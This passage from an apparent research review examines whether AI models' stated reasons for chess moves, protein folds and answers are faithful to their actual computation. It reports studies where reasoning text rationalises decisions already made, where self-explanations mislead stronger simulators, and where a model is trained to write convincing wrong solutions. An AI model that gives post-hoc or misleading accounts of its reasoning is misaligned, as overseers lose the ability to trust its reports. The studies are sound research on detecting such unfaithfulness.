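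We can't tell from these results which order is better. Each test compared one order with no intermediate step, and one test measured the accuracy of structures while the other measured the accuracy of answers about location.

The evidence doesn't fully support Ma and colleagues' claim that the written step makes the model less of a "black box" by showing its reasoning. The descriptions in the first test come from the data about subunits. Stating that a protein consists of two identical chains may help ProtTeX recall similar proteins, in which case the text would influence the structure. But it doesn't explain why either chain folds as it does.

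The tests also lacked the control that Lu and colleagues used for RumiFold's evidence. If ProtTeX's structures improved just as much with a description of a different protein, the content of the description could not be the cause.

### Finding the reasons from outside

Researchers have made more progress in explaining why models predict a fold by examining the models' hidden states directly. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares the predictors ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. In all three, the early layers carry chemical information, such as charge, from the sequence into vectors that represent pairs of amino acids. Later layers represent the distances between the amino acids.

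The researchers could make the model fold a segment into a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself, by altering either the part of the early states that represents charge or the distances in the later layers. So for these models, "opposite charges attract" could be at least part of a faithful explanation of a contact. The experiment shows that the models use charge, although they may have learned which charges tend to go together without representing any force.

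*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) breaks ESMFold's hidden states into simpler features, traces how features in one layer influence those in later layers, and confirms these links by intervening while the model folds a protein.

Lu and colleagues did something similar with RumiFold's language model. They blanked out each amino acid in turn and recorded which other amino acids' states changed. Of the strongest links between distant parts of the chain, 54 percent were real contacts, compared with 1.6 percent of all such pairs. In a version trained only to fold, disabling the four attention heads that followed contacts most closely lowered the local accuracy score from 0.84 to 0.68, while disabling four random heads barely changed it.

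For the invented protein, these methods could show that the predicted contact depended on both the lysine and the glutamate, and perhaps on their charges. They would not easily separate the effect of charge from the effect of patterns the model learned from related proteins or from one similar structure.

These methods also require researchers to have access to a model's hidden states and be able to change them. RumiFold can report how far apart two amino acids are in its structure, and it can often describe a protein's function. None of RumiFold, Calpha or ProtTeX has been shown to explain in its own words why it predicted a particular fold.

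## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Lu and colleagues erased RumiFold's stored information about amino acids to find out which ones its answers depended on. A researcher can run a similar experiment in chess by moving a piece, because explanations of chess moves refer to pieces and squares.

### Two tests on one checkmate

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change a factor it mentions and see whether the answer changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, describes a version in which researchers build a new prompt from the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning, then check whether the model does what that reasoning implies. The other way is to change or remove the explanation itself and see whether the answer changes.

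In the back-rank mate, the explanation for Re8 is that Black's pawns on f7, g7 and h7 block the king's escape. If the h7 pawn is on h6 instead, the king can escape to h7, and Re8 is only a check. If the blocked squares were the model's real reason for choosing Re8, then in this new position it should stop calling the move mate and give it a lower probability.

The chosen move alone could be misleading here, because Re8 is still a harmless check that the model might play for some other reason. A finer measure uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the move:

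effect of a change = log odds of Re8 before − log odds of Re8 after

A fall from 95 to 40 percent is an effect of 3.35 in log-odds. Adding a white pawn on a2, which has no bearing on the mate, should have an effect near zero. Researchers need this comparison because without it, a model whose moves change after any edit would seem to depend on every factor it names.

Even a large effect doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. The model might only have learned to play Re8 when it sees a king behind three unmoved pawns. Moving the h-pawn breaks that pattern too, so the probability of Re8 would fall in either case. Other changes can separate the two possibilities:

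| Change to the position | Is Re8 mate? | Probability of Re8 if the model checks the stated reasons | Probability of Re8 if it matches the pawn pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pawn added on a2 | Yes | Stays high | Stays high |
| Pawn moved from h7 to h6 | No | Falls | Falls |
| Pawn moved to h6, white bishop added on d3 | Yes | Stays high | Falls |
| Black rook added on a8 | No | Falls | Stays high |

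The bishop on d3 guards h7, so the king is trapped again even though the pawn has moved. The rook on a8 can capture on e8, although the three pawns are still in place.

To test whether the written explanation influenced the move, the researcher edits it and leaves the board unchanged, for instance by replacing the sentence about the pawns with "The king can escape to h7." In the earlier notation, this compares p(a|x,e) with p(a|x,e′), where e′ is the edited explanation. If the probability of Re8 stays the same, the sentence had no influence on the move. The original explanation could still be faithful, though, because the model might have checked the pawns before it wrote anything. The researcher can test whether the pawns influenced the move by editing the board.

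If a model chooses its move before writing the explanation, or produces the two in parallel, the explanation can't affect that move. Only changing the board or the model's internal states can then help show whether the stated reason is the real one.

### The sceptical argument

There is a general argument for doubting that training can produce faithful explanations:

1. Training rewards text that resembles good explanations.
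2. A model can produce such text without access to the computation that chose its move.
3. So training does not ensure that the text is a true report of that computation.

The claim about rewards describes current chess models fairly well. C1-4B and QUEEN both learned from explanations that other language models had written, and LoGos's reward did not depend on the explanation.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes an alternative, a reward based on the model's own behaviour. A program changes a factor in the prompt and records whether the decision flips. The model earns the reward if its explanation mentions a factor that flipped the decision or leaves out one that didn't. In the mate example, the model would have to mention the pawn on h7 and not a pawn on a2.

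*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses a broader reward. A second model, called a simulator, reads the explanation and predicts what the first model will do on related inputs. The explanation scores well if the prediction is right. For example, a simulator that reads that Black's pawns trap the king should be able to predict that the first model will stop calling Re8 mate once the pawn is on h6.

Such rewards address the objection in principle, but the results so far are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training two Qwen models, one small and one very large, to explain their own mistakes and unusual behaviour. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of five simulators predict what the models would do. After training, they helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the models made specific, confident and often wrong claims about what would change their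 answers.

Some evidence also supports the claim that a model can write good explanations without access to its own computation. Professional players wrote sensible reasons for AlphaGo's moves after seeing only a few numbers from its network. LoGos's misused Go terms show that fluent text can fail to match even the position on the board.

The main objection is that an explanation written before the move can be part of the computation that produces it. The smaller version of LoGos, for example, chose far better moves after training on written analyses than after training to output only a move. If a model needs to write down a line of play to find its move, that line is at least a partial record of how it found the move. The objection applies only to sentences that help the model choose. LoGos's remarks about rolling a stone between its fingers come from the same texts as its useful calculations,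 and a reader can't easily tell which sentences affected the move.

The argument also doesn't prove that trained explanations are unfaithful. A model may learn to report its computation because that is the easiest way to produce a good explanation, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Researchers have to test whether the explanations are faithful, because they can't infer it from the training method.

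Tests of general reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, have given different results for different models and tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes removing single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent of the time on medical questions. For most of the general-purpose models, the steps had little effect on the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple program could read a model's final answer from its internal states before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests the model had already chosen its answer, although it could have started with a guess and then checked it. o4-mini dates from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

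### Do the reasons point to the move?

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) tested explanations of 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. Most of the tests used explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in brief, calculating and teaching styles. The model played chess poorly, with about half its moves legal and 8 percent matching the puzzle's solution.

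In the behavioural test, Parfenova removed all direct mentions of the move from each explanation, then gave a language model the position and the remaining text and asked which move the text was about. As the reader, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own earlier move in 38 to 40 percent of cases and the correct solution in only 6 to 9 percent. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move in 6 to 10 percent of cases.

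A reader might also guess the move from the position alone. Parfenova checked for this on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each reader named GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the reader received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of a different puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
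| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanations helped mainly because they named the move. Once Parfenova removed the move, the remaining reasons added so little that the gain could be chance. Some of the full explanations' benefit also comes from formatting, since Llama gave a readable move in 51 percent of cases when it saw only the position and 88 percent when it saw the full text.

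Recoverability is only loosely related to faithfulness, and Parfenova calls it a proxy. A commentator who invents a reason after the fact can still point clearly to the move, and a faithful explanation can fail the test if the masking removes too much. For example, Parfenova's stricter masking deletes all mentions of squares, which would remove most of the content of "the pawns on f7, g7 and h7 block the king".

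The token-level test measured whether the text changes a model's preferences. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move in the same 50 puzzles. Given only the position, it ranked the solution among its top three moves in 36 to 42 percent of puzzles, depending on the group. Adding GPT-4.1-mini's explanation, with mentions of the move and all squares removed, changed that percentage by −6, +2 and 0 points for the three styles, which is consistent with no effect.

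Explanations from the wrong puzzle had a larger effect, lowering the share by 16 points in the brief style and 18 in the calculating style. So explanatory text can influence a model's choice of move, as the objection to the sceptical argument requires. But here the text was about a different position, and it made the model's choices worse. The test also measured how Qwen responded to GPT-4.1-mini's text, which can't show why GPT-4.1-mini chose its own moves.

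Chess vocabulary was also a poor guide to whether a move was correct. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's move could be recovered from its explanation in 55 percent of cases when the explanation mentioned a typical idea for that kind of ending, such as a passed pawn, and in 26 percent when it didn't. But the moves were correct about equally often, 14 and 11 percent of the time. In rook endings, moves were also easier to recover from explanations that mentioned a typical idea, but fewer of those moves were correct.

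Parfenova ran a smaller experiment similar to the test of moving the pawn from h7 to h6. She shifted a king or pawn in 25 puzzles, and the model's move changed in 96 percent of the altered positions. This shows that the model responds to the board. But she didn't use the model's explanation to choose which piece to shift, and when nearly every edit changes the move, a change is little evidence for any particular reason.

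### How training separated the text from the move

Parfenova studied models with no special chess training. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026), Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu tracked how a model's reasoning changes as it learns chess. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, on different data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each.

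One copy learned mainly to name the best move with no reasoning. Another learned mainly to write out four to six moves of best play by both sides, followed by the expected change in the evaluation. A third learned from both kinds of data in turn. During reinforcement learning, all three wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the reward depended on their answers.

The table shows each model before and after reinforcement learning. Move quality is the average rank of the model's legal moves, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. In the last column, another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scores the reasoning from 1 to 10 on how effective, efficient and consistent with the final move it is.

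| Main training data | Move quality | Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Lines of best play | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Both | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The model that had learned single moves improved greatly at chess, but its reasoning stopped matching the moves it played. In one example, the reasoning discusses moving the king to f2, notes that king moves need care, and suggests activating the rooks. The model then answers b2b3, a move the reasoning doesn't mention. The judge gave this 1 out of 10 for faithfulness.

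Reinforcement learning also made this model's text more accurate in one respect, since far more of the moves it mentioned were legal. So the same training can make the statements in an explanation more accurate while making the explanation less relevant to the decision.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to find good moves internally but was weak at reasoning in words, so it may have been rationalising a move it had "already decided". The model trained on lines had been trained more on writing out a sequence of moves that led to an evaluation. Both models received the same kind of reward, which fits the sceptical argument, because the reward allowed both faithful and unfaithful text and earlier training influenced which one the model wrote.

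But training on lines didn't always protect the reasoning. In smaller runs with a quarter as much data before reinforcement learning, the reasoning score fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with lines alone and from 4.7 to 3.1 with lines and a mixture of other data. The study also used only one base model.

Its measure of faithfulness is also limited because the judge checked whether the final move fitted the reasoning, not whether the reasoning caused it. A low score is good evidence of a problem, because considerations about the king and rooks can hardly have led to b2b3 if the text never connects them to that move. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model can choose a move first and then write reasoning that leads to it. A more direct test would be to delete or alter the reasoning and check whether the move changes. The judge's faithfulness scores also correlated only moderately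 with those of two human experts from the research team (0.68 and 0.43).

### QUEEN's disagreement with Leela

QUEEN reads Leela's internal states, so it could have learned to reconstruct Leela's preferred move and attach an explanation afterwards, which would make the explanation unfaithful. To check this, Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one (expected win rates within 3 percent).

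QUEEN chose Leela's preferred move in 46.2 percent of these positions, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1 percent, and some other move in 14.7 percent. QUEEN therefore isn't copying Leela's preferred move exactly, since a model that did would have chosen it every time.

It could still be an imprecise copy. When five moves are almost equally good, a small error in reading Leela's preferences can change which move comes first. Bhaskar and colleagues chose such positions because they reveal a model's own preferences, but a slightly inaccurate copy would also disagree with Leela most often in these positions.

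More importantly, the check looks only at where QUEEN's moves come from, not at its text. For example, QUEEN might have learned during training to favor quiet moves, and so often disagree with Leela, but still choose the quiet move first and then invent a reason for it. Conversely, a model that always played Leela's move could explain it faithfully by naming the factors that led Leela to it.

To test QUEEN's text directly, researchers would have to edit it before the first mention of the best move, which comes early. Otherwise, QUEEN could copy the move it had already named. They could also alter Leela's internal states for one square, such as h7, while QUEEN writes, and see whether the move and the stated reasons change together.

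### What Leela computes before it moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues have already done experiments of this kind on Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they asked whether a Leela network without search looks ahead to future moves or relies only on patterns in the current position. The network was earlier and smaller than QUEEN's. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't.

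Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Leela looks ahead. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. The researchers ran Leela on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied Leela's internal state for one square from the altered run into the original run.

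Replacing the tenth-layer state of the square where White's next move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. No other square had an average effect above 0.55, except the square of the first move and the one that differed in the altered position. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program, called a probe, that predicted White's next move from Leela's internal states with 92 percent accuracy.

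These results apply to difficult tactical puzzles with one clear line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends them and finds that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It also finds evidence that Leela considers several lines, and that its look-ahead varies a lot with the position.

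A language model trained to describe the line that Leela represents internally would base its explanation on Leela's computation rather than on a human's or a chatbot's idea of a good reason. But Leela can represent a line without choosing its move because of it.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed this gap by working out which move the same Leela network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have played the winning move if it had stopped at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Jenner and colleagues' methods showed that Leela was still looking ahead in these positions and representing the winning line.

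Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, and Leela replaced 68 percent of them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues traced this to the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers altered the network's internal states to counter that bias, it found the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

Suppose a language model reads Leela's middle layers and writes that White can sacrifice the knight and mate on h4, but Leela plays a quiet rook move. The text correctly describes the position and what Leela represented. But Leela played the rook move because a general preference for safety overrode the sacrifice. A faithful explanation would have to mention that preference, which nobody writing commentary on the game would think to include. Training therefore has to use internal states that influenced the chosen move, and researchers can establish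 that influence only by changing those states and observing the effect.

### Training a model to report its own computation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, turned such experiments into training data. They ran an experiment on a language model, wrote down the result in words, and trained a copy of the model to predict it. The loss is

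L = −log p(E = T(M,q) | q)

Here q is a question about the model M, T(M,q) is the experiment's answer, and E is the explanation the copy writes. The reference text comes from measuring M, so a fluent but false explanation increases the loss.

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" added at the end. The trained copy had to say whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. In another, they replaced some of the model's internal states while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the copy had to predict the effect. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right.

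| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model reported an effect from the hint in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint affected its answer in about half. So a model may need training before it can report even a simple influence on its answer.

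Li and colleagues argue that a model has "privileged access" to its own computation, since the trained Qwen explained itself better than the trained Llama explained it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes that such results show introspection, because a copy of a model represents information the same way as the original, while a different model first has to learn to read the original's representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also cites a result against privileged access, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than that of other models.

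For chess, the practical question is whether a language model can learn to explain Leela, a very different network, and it matters little whether the advantage counts as introspection. Another of Li and colleagues' results is encouraging. When the larger Llama-3.1-70B described what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B represent, it scored 63.9 out of 100. After preliminary training to align the two models' internal states, it scored 74.1, close to the smaller model's 76.2 for describing itself. QUEEN's training on questions about the board has a similar purpose, but it teaches the language model to read facts about the position, not the causes of Leela's moves.

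Another method needs no labelled experiments. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an internal state in ordinary English and a second model rebuilds the state from that description. The reward is higher when the rebuilt state is closer to the original. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B often identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from such descriptions than from the essay itself, so the descriptions can reveal information that a model holds but doesn't normally state. The main objection, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, is that a description can identify what a state contains without explaining the model's decision. For example, a perfect description of Leela's middle layers would still include the knight sacrifice that Leela went on to reject.

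None of the chess or Go models discussed so far learned to explain its moves from measurements of this kind. Among the protein models, RumiFold came closest because it was trained on distances in its own predicted structures.

Developers could do something similar in chess by changing each piece and each square's internal state in turn, measuring the effect on the log odds of the chosen move, and training the model to name the factors with the largest effects. For the back-rank mate, those factors should include the pawn on h7 but not a pawn on a2. The edits with the bishop and the black rook could then help show why the pawns matter.

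Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained only the copy, so the copy learned to explain the original rather than the model it became through training. If QUEEN's developers trained the same weights to choose moves and explain them, each round of training could change how QUEEN chooses moves and make the earlier measurements out of date. They could repeat the measurements after each round, or freeze the part that chooses the move and train a separate part to explain it.

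The method also works best for reasons that a researcher can change one at a time. A researcher can easily move a pawn on h7, but a Go player who says that a stone "builds influence" is referring to its relationship with much of the board, and no single edit removes that influence while leaving everything else the same.

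## What explaining costs in strength and accuracy

To measure how much strength a model loses by explaining its moves, researchers would ideally train two copies of it on the same positions for the same number of steps, with one copy giving only moves and the other also giving reasons. Few studies come close to this, and most compare models that also differ in other ways. The models in the protein studies don't explain their folds, so those studies mainly measure the effect of using one network for both folding and language.

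A model could get worse in at least four ways. Training on text can shift shared weights away from values that produce good answers. It can also erase skills the model already had. An expert's knowledge can be lost when it is put into words. A model that has to justify its moves may also start to prefer moves that are easy to justify.

### Two losses pulling on the same weights

A model that learns both tasks at once minimises the weighted sum from earlier, L_answer + λ · L_explanation. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the gradients g_a for the answer and g_e for the explanation. In the simplest kind of training, each step changes the weights by

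−η(g_a + λ·g_e)

where η is a small number called the step size. To estimate the effect on the answer loss, multiply each weight's change by the matching entry of g_a and add up the results. A dot between two gradients stands for this sum of products, and g_a·g_a is |g_a|², the squared length of g_a. The answer loss therefore falls by about

η(|g_a|² + λ·g_a·g_e)

Training on answers alone would give a fall of η|g_a|². The rest depends on whether the two gradients agree. Suppose that |g_a|² = 1 and g_a·g_e = −0.5, so that changes that improve the explanation tend to make the answer worse:

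| Weight λ on the explanation | Fall in the answer loss per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | η |
| 1 | 0.5η |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5η (the loss rises) |

Suppose the answer gradient g_a has length 1 and its dot product with the explanation gradient g_e is −0.5. Progress on the answer then halves when the explanation loss has weight λ = 1, and stops at λ = 2. The dot product can also be positive. At +0.5, with λ = 1 and learning rate η, the answer loss would fall by about 1.5η per step instead of η, so learning to explain would speed up learning to play.

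Slower progress doesn't have to make the final model weaker, because developers can train for longer. But the model can stay weaker if training settles at a point where the answer and explanation gradients cancel out (g_a = −λ·g_e) without both being zero. The model could then improve its answers only by making its explanations worse. A larger network may be able to do both well.

Liu and colleagues set the weight on Calpha's structure loss to 28.9, which evens out the sizes of the gradients. It doesn't change their directions, so two gradients of equal size can still conflict.

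### Folding in a network that also handles language

RumiFold gives some idea of how large the conflict is in practice. Lu and colleagues trained one version to fold proteins and answer questions, and another only to fold. On the 334 single-chain proteins of the FoldBench test set, the version that answers questions averaged a TM-score of 0.840, against 0.846 for the folding-only version. On CASP16 the scores were 0.714 and 0.720.

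A loss of 0.006 is small, and the comparison may overstate it, because some of the gap could come from less training on folding. The folding-only version trained for 176,000 updates, all on folding. The other version had about 95,000 updates before its final training on particular tasks, and most of those were split between folding and other work.

A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem. When Lu and colleagues gave RumiFold its final training in predicting protein functions, they included a small folding loss, and its TM-score on FoldBench rose by 0.001, well within chance. When they trained the folding-only version to predict functions, using an added output module that picks from a list of labels, its score fell by 0.007.

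Calpha's results are less reassuring. Liu and colleagues compared it with a more direct system. In both, a protein encoder reads the sequence and a SimpleFold structure head generates the coordinates, but in Calpha the encoder's output passes through the chat model before reaching the structure head.

| Test set | Calpha | Direct system | Difference for chains of 300 to 600 amino acids |
|---|---|---|---|
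| FoldBench | 0.808 | 0.822 | −0.044 |
| CASP16 | 0.635 | 0.682 | −0.160 |
| Recent structures | 0.900 | 0.917 | −0.025 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance on all three test sets for chains of 100 to 299 amino acids, but are unlikely to be due to chance on any of them for chains of 300 to 600. For these longer chains, Calpha did better on only one of 34 entries on CASP16.

Unfortunately, Liu and colleagues also trained the two systems differently. They retrained the direct system's 3-billion-weight structure head for 10,000 steps, but in Calpha they froze that head and trained only the small connecting network, for 30,000 steps. They also trained Calpha's connecting network on longer segments towards the end (up to 512 amino acids, versus 256 for the direct system), which should have helped Calpha with long chains.

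Calpha's chat model learned to fold from chains cut to 256 amino acids, and Liu and colleagues then froze it. Its trouble with long chains may come mostly from too little practice with them and have little to do with language.

The published version of SimpleFold, which Liu and colleagues did not retrain, scored higher than both systems, with 0.842 on FoldBench and 0.704 on CASP16. It is a reasonable second comparison because Calpha uses the published head unchanged. Against it, the loss in score from going through the chat model looks larger, at 0.034 on FoldBench and 0.069 on CASP16. But the published system's connection to its encoder was trained differently. A fair estimate would need a direct system and a Calpha trained in the same way, which neither comparison has.

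Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not measure how much accuracy a model loses by explaining its folds, because neither RumiFold nor Calpha learned to explain its predictions in writing.

### Forgetting

A model can also lose a skill because its developers have stopped training that skill. A well-trained model starts near a minimum of its answer loss, where g_a is close to zero, so the first steps of training on something else do little harm. The harm grows as the weights move further from that minimum, and without L_answer in the sum, no term pulls them back toward it.

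Calpha did worse on a test of general knowledge after its protein training. Liu and colleagues gave it 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, before and after the training. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 70.3 percent, a difference of about 25 questions. With so few questions, the true loss could be a few points larger or smaller, but it is probably real. The loss matters because a model needs chemistry and biology, as well as folding skill, to explain a protein.

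Liu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making general text and reasoning a quarter of Calpha's language training, but they also let training change all 9 billion weights of the chat model.

Lu and colleagues were more careful with RumiFold. Besides freezing the chat model's original weights, they added 823,000 ordinary conversations to the training data, with replies by the original model, and penalised RumiFold when its next-word probabilities drifted from the original's. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated earlier board questions in QUEEN's training for the same reason. The repeated questions made up 20 percent of the last of the four stages.

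Training on proteins can even improve a language model's general reasoning. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* describes Fold2Reason, a method that starts with the same chat model as Calpha and comes from an overlapping team. The researchers took 1,000 proteins with known structures and used a program to write 12 questions about each, such as whether two amino acids touch. They trained the chat model to answer the questions and used a second loss to make its hidden states encode the protein's shape.

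The researchers then removed everything specific to proteins and tested the chat model on ten sets of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning problems. Its average accuracy rose by 3.23 percentage points, from 45.09 to 48.33 percent, and it improved on all ten. Three separate training runs gave gains of 3.12, 3.19 and 3.40 points.

The researchers also tested whether any training in this format would have worked as well. In a simpler setup without the shape loss, training on the real protein questions raised the average by 3.22 points. When they calculated the answers from a random arrangement of points that the model never saw, the gain was 0.92 points. Training the model to copy answer codes, or to learn answers taken from other proteins, lowered the average slightly. So most of the gain depended on the answers being true of the proteins.

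The benefit varies between models. The same questions raised the average score of InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, by 1.53 points but made no clear difference to Gemma-4-12B. Fold2Reason trained only about 47 million added weights, for 375 steps, while Calpha's training was far longer and changed the whole chat model. That may be why Fold2Reason's model gained and Calpha's lost, although the two studies used different tests.

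Lu and colleagues found a related benefit. RumiFold scored 0.683 out of 1 for predicting protein functions, while a similar model that had never learned to fold scored 0.638. These results show that folding and language can help each other inside one network. Neither study tested whether writing reasons for a fold makes the predicted fold more or less accurate.

### Verbalization debt

Some knowledge may get lost because words can't carry it. Harini and colleagues define verbalization debt as the gap between the two versions of LLAMIA described earlier, one that receives Leela's hidden states as well as its text summary and one that receives only the summary. The debt on a task is

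score with hidden states and text − score with text only

They measured it on six kinds of task. The table adds five of these comparisons to the game commentary scores given earlier.

| Task and measure | Hidden states and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human players' moves (share correct) | 53% | 45% |
| The same for grandmasters, players short of time and uneven pairings | 49% | 39% |
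| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting people find them (correlation) | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Commenting on single moves (word overlap with human comments) | 45.8 | 33.2 |

A text-only language model is less accurate than one that can read Leela's hidden states. The gap is smallest for predicting ordinary human moves, where a list of Leela's top moves is already a good guide, and largest for judging how interesting a puzzle is. Using a larger language model doesn't remove the gap. On puzzle interest, a text-only model with 14 billion weights scored 0.08, while a model with 4 billion weights that could read the hidden states scored 0.38. In a small test with Go, the text-only model was also about 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves.

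None of these tasks measures playing strength, so the debt can't be converted into Elo. Because both versions of LLAMIA answer in words, the comparison shows what is lost when knowledge goes into the language model as text, but not what is lost when the model has to put its own knowledge into text.

The loss in strength also depends on what the text contains. Leela's summary was short and had a fixed format. A longer one with every legal move, several continuations and some facts about king safety might have reduced the loss, so part of it may come from a poor summary rather than from the limits of language.

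Bhaskar and colleagues use the term more loosely when they call the gap in strength between QUEEN and Leela "a form of verbalization debt". QUEEN takes Leela's hidden states directly as input, so it avoids verbalization debt as originally defined. If using words weakens QUEEN's play, the loss occurs when it writes its analysis and derives a move from it.

The gap may have other causes. QUEEN's language model started with almost no chess training. Its rating rose greatly over the seven rounds and was still rising in the last one, even though it had to explain its moves throughout, so much of the original gap must have come from a lack of training. To find out how much of the remaining gap comes from having to explain moves, someone would have to train a version of QUEEN that reads the same hidden states and outputs only a move.

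### Preferring moves that are easy to explain

Rewarding a model for its explanation as well as its answer could make its explanations more faithful, but it could also change which moves the model chooses.

Suppose a chess model's reward is its chance of winning plus 0.1 times a score for its explanation, and it has two candidate moves. The numbers are invented:

| Move | Chance of winning | Explanation score | Total reward |
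|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Obvious attack | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

With a weight above about 0.083 on the explanation, training would favour the attack, lowering the chance of winning by five percentage points. With a smaller weight, the model would play the better move and explain it badly.

An explanation-first model can develop the same preference without any reward for explanations. It writes its analysis before choosing a move, so it will rarely play a move if it hasn't learned to write analysis that leads to it. Existing models offer little evidence either way, because LoGos's reward ignored explanation quality and QUEEN learned from texts that researchers had selected for their moves.

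The best-known evidence comes from school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They also trained a model to write wrong solutions that looked right, so that the verifier would learn to detect them. The honest solutions became easier for people to check in limited time, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. This loss is known as the legibility tax.

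Later work suggests that the tax is avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed solver to find the solution and trains a second model, the translator, to rewrite it in a form that is easy to check. The solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, although the researchers had not yet measured this with human readers.

The paper also raises a second possible cause of the original tax. In the earlier method, the model had to write its checkable solution without a chance to think first. It may have lost accuracy because it had nowhere to do rough work, in which case requiring clear solutions may reduce accuracy only slightly by itself.

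Mathematics suits a translator well because the solver's output is already a chain of steps, and a reader can verify the answer by checking each one. Leela outputs probabilities and a value, so a chess translator would have to find the steps before it could rewrite them.

### Whether the best moves have short reasons

A reward for clear explanations would do the most harm if some of the best moves have no short reason that a person could follow. One reason to think so is that an engine with search prefers a move because its evaluations of thousands of positions come out slightly better. A few sentences, which are all that most people will check, can convey very little of that. A player who makes only moves that a few sentences can justify would therefore sometimes have to pass up the best one.

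An engine can also support its move by showing what happens after the alternatives. If a player asks why another move wouldn't work, the engine can play on from there and win. But the player may then ask about a different reply, and answering could take another whole game. Even a patient player learns only that each alternative is worse and has to work out the general idea alone. This is especially hard in Go, where a move worth two points more than the alternative may look no better for a hundred moves.

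The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a decision based on many evaluations has no short reason. Thousands of evaluations can all depend on one simple fact. In the back-rank mate, every Black reply fails because the king has no free square and no black piece can reach the back rank. A short reason exists when the positions share a feature people can recognise, and people can learn to recognise new features.

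Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. Been Kim, who had argued for developing a language for what only machines represent, was a co-author. The team looked for directions in AlphaZero's hidden states that separated the lines it preferred from weaker ones, and treated each as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

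Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are too few to estimate the improvement precisely, and some of it might have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that people can learn from AlphaZero at least some concepts that human players had missed.

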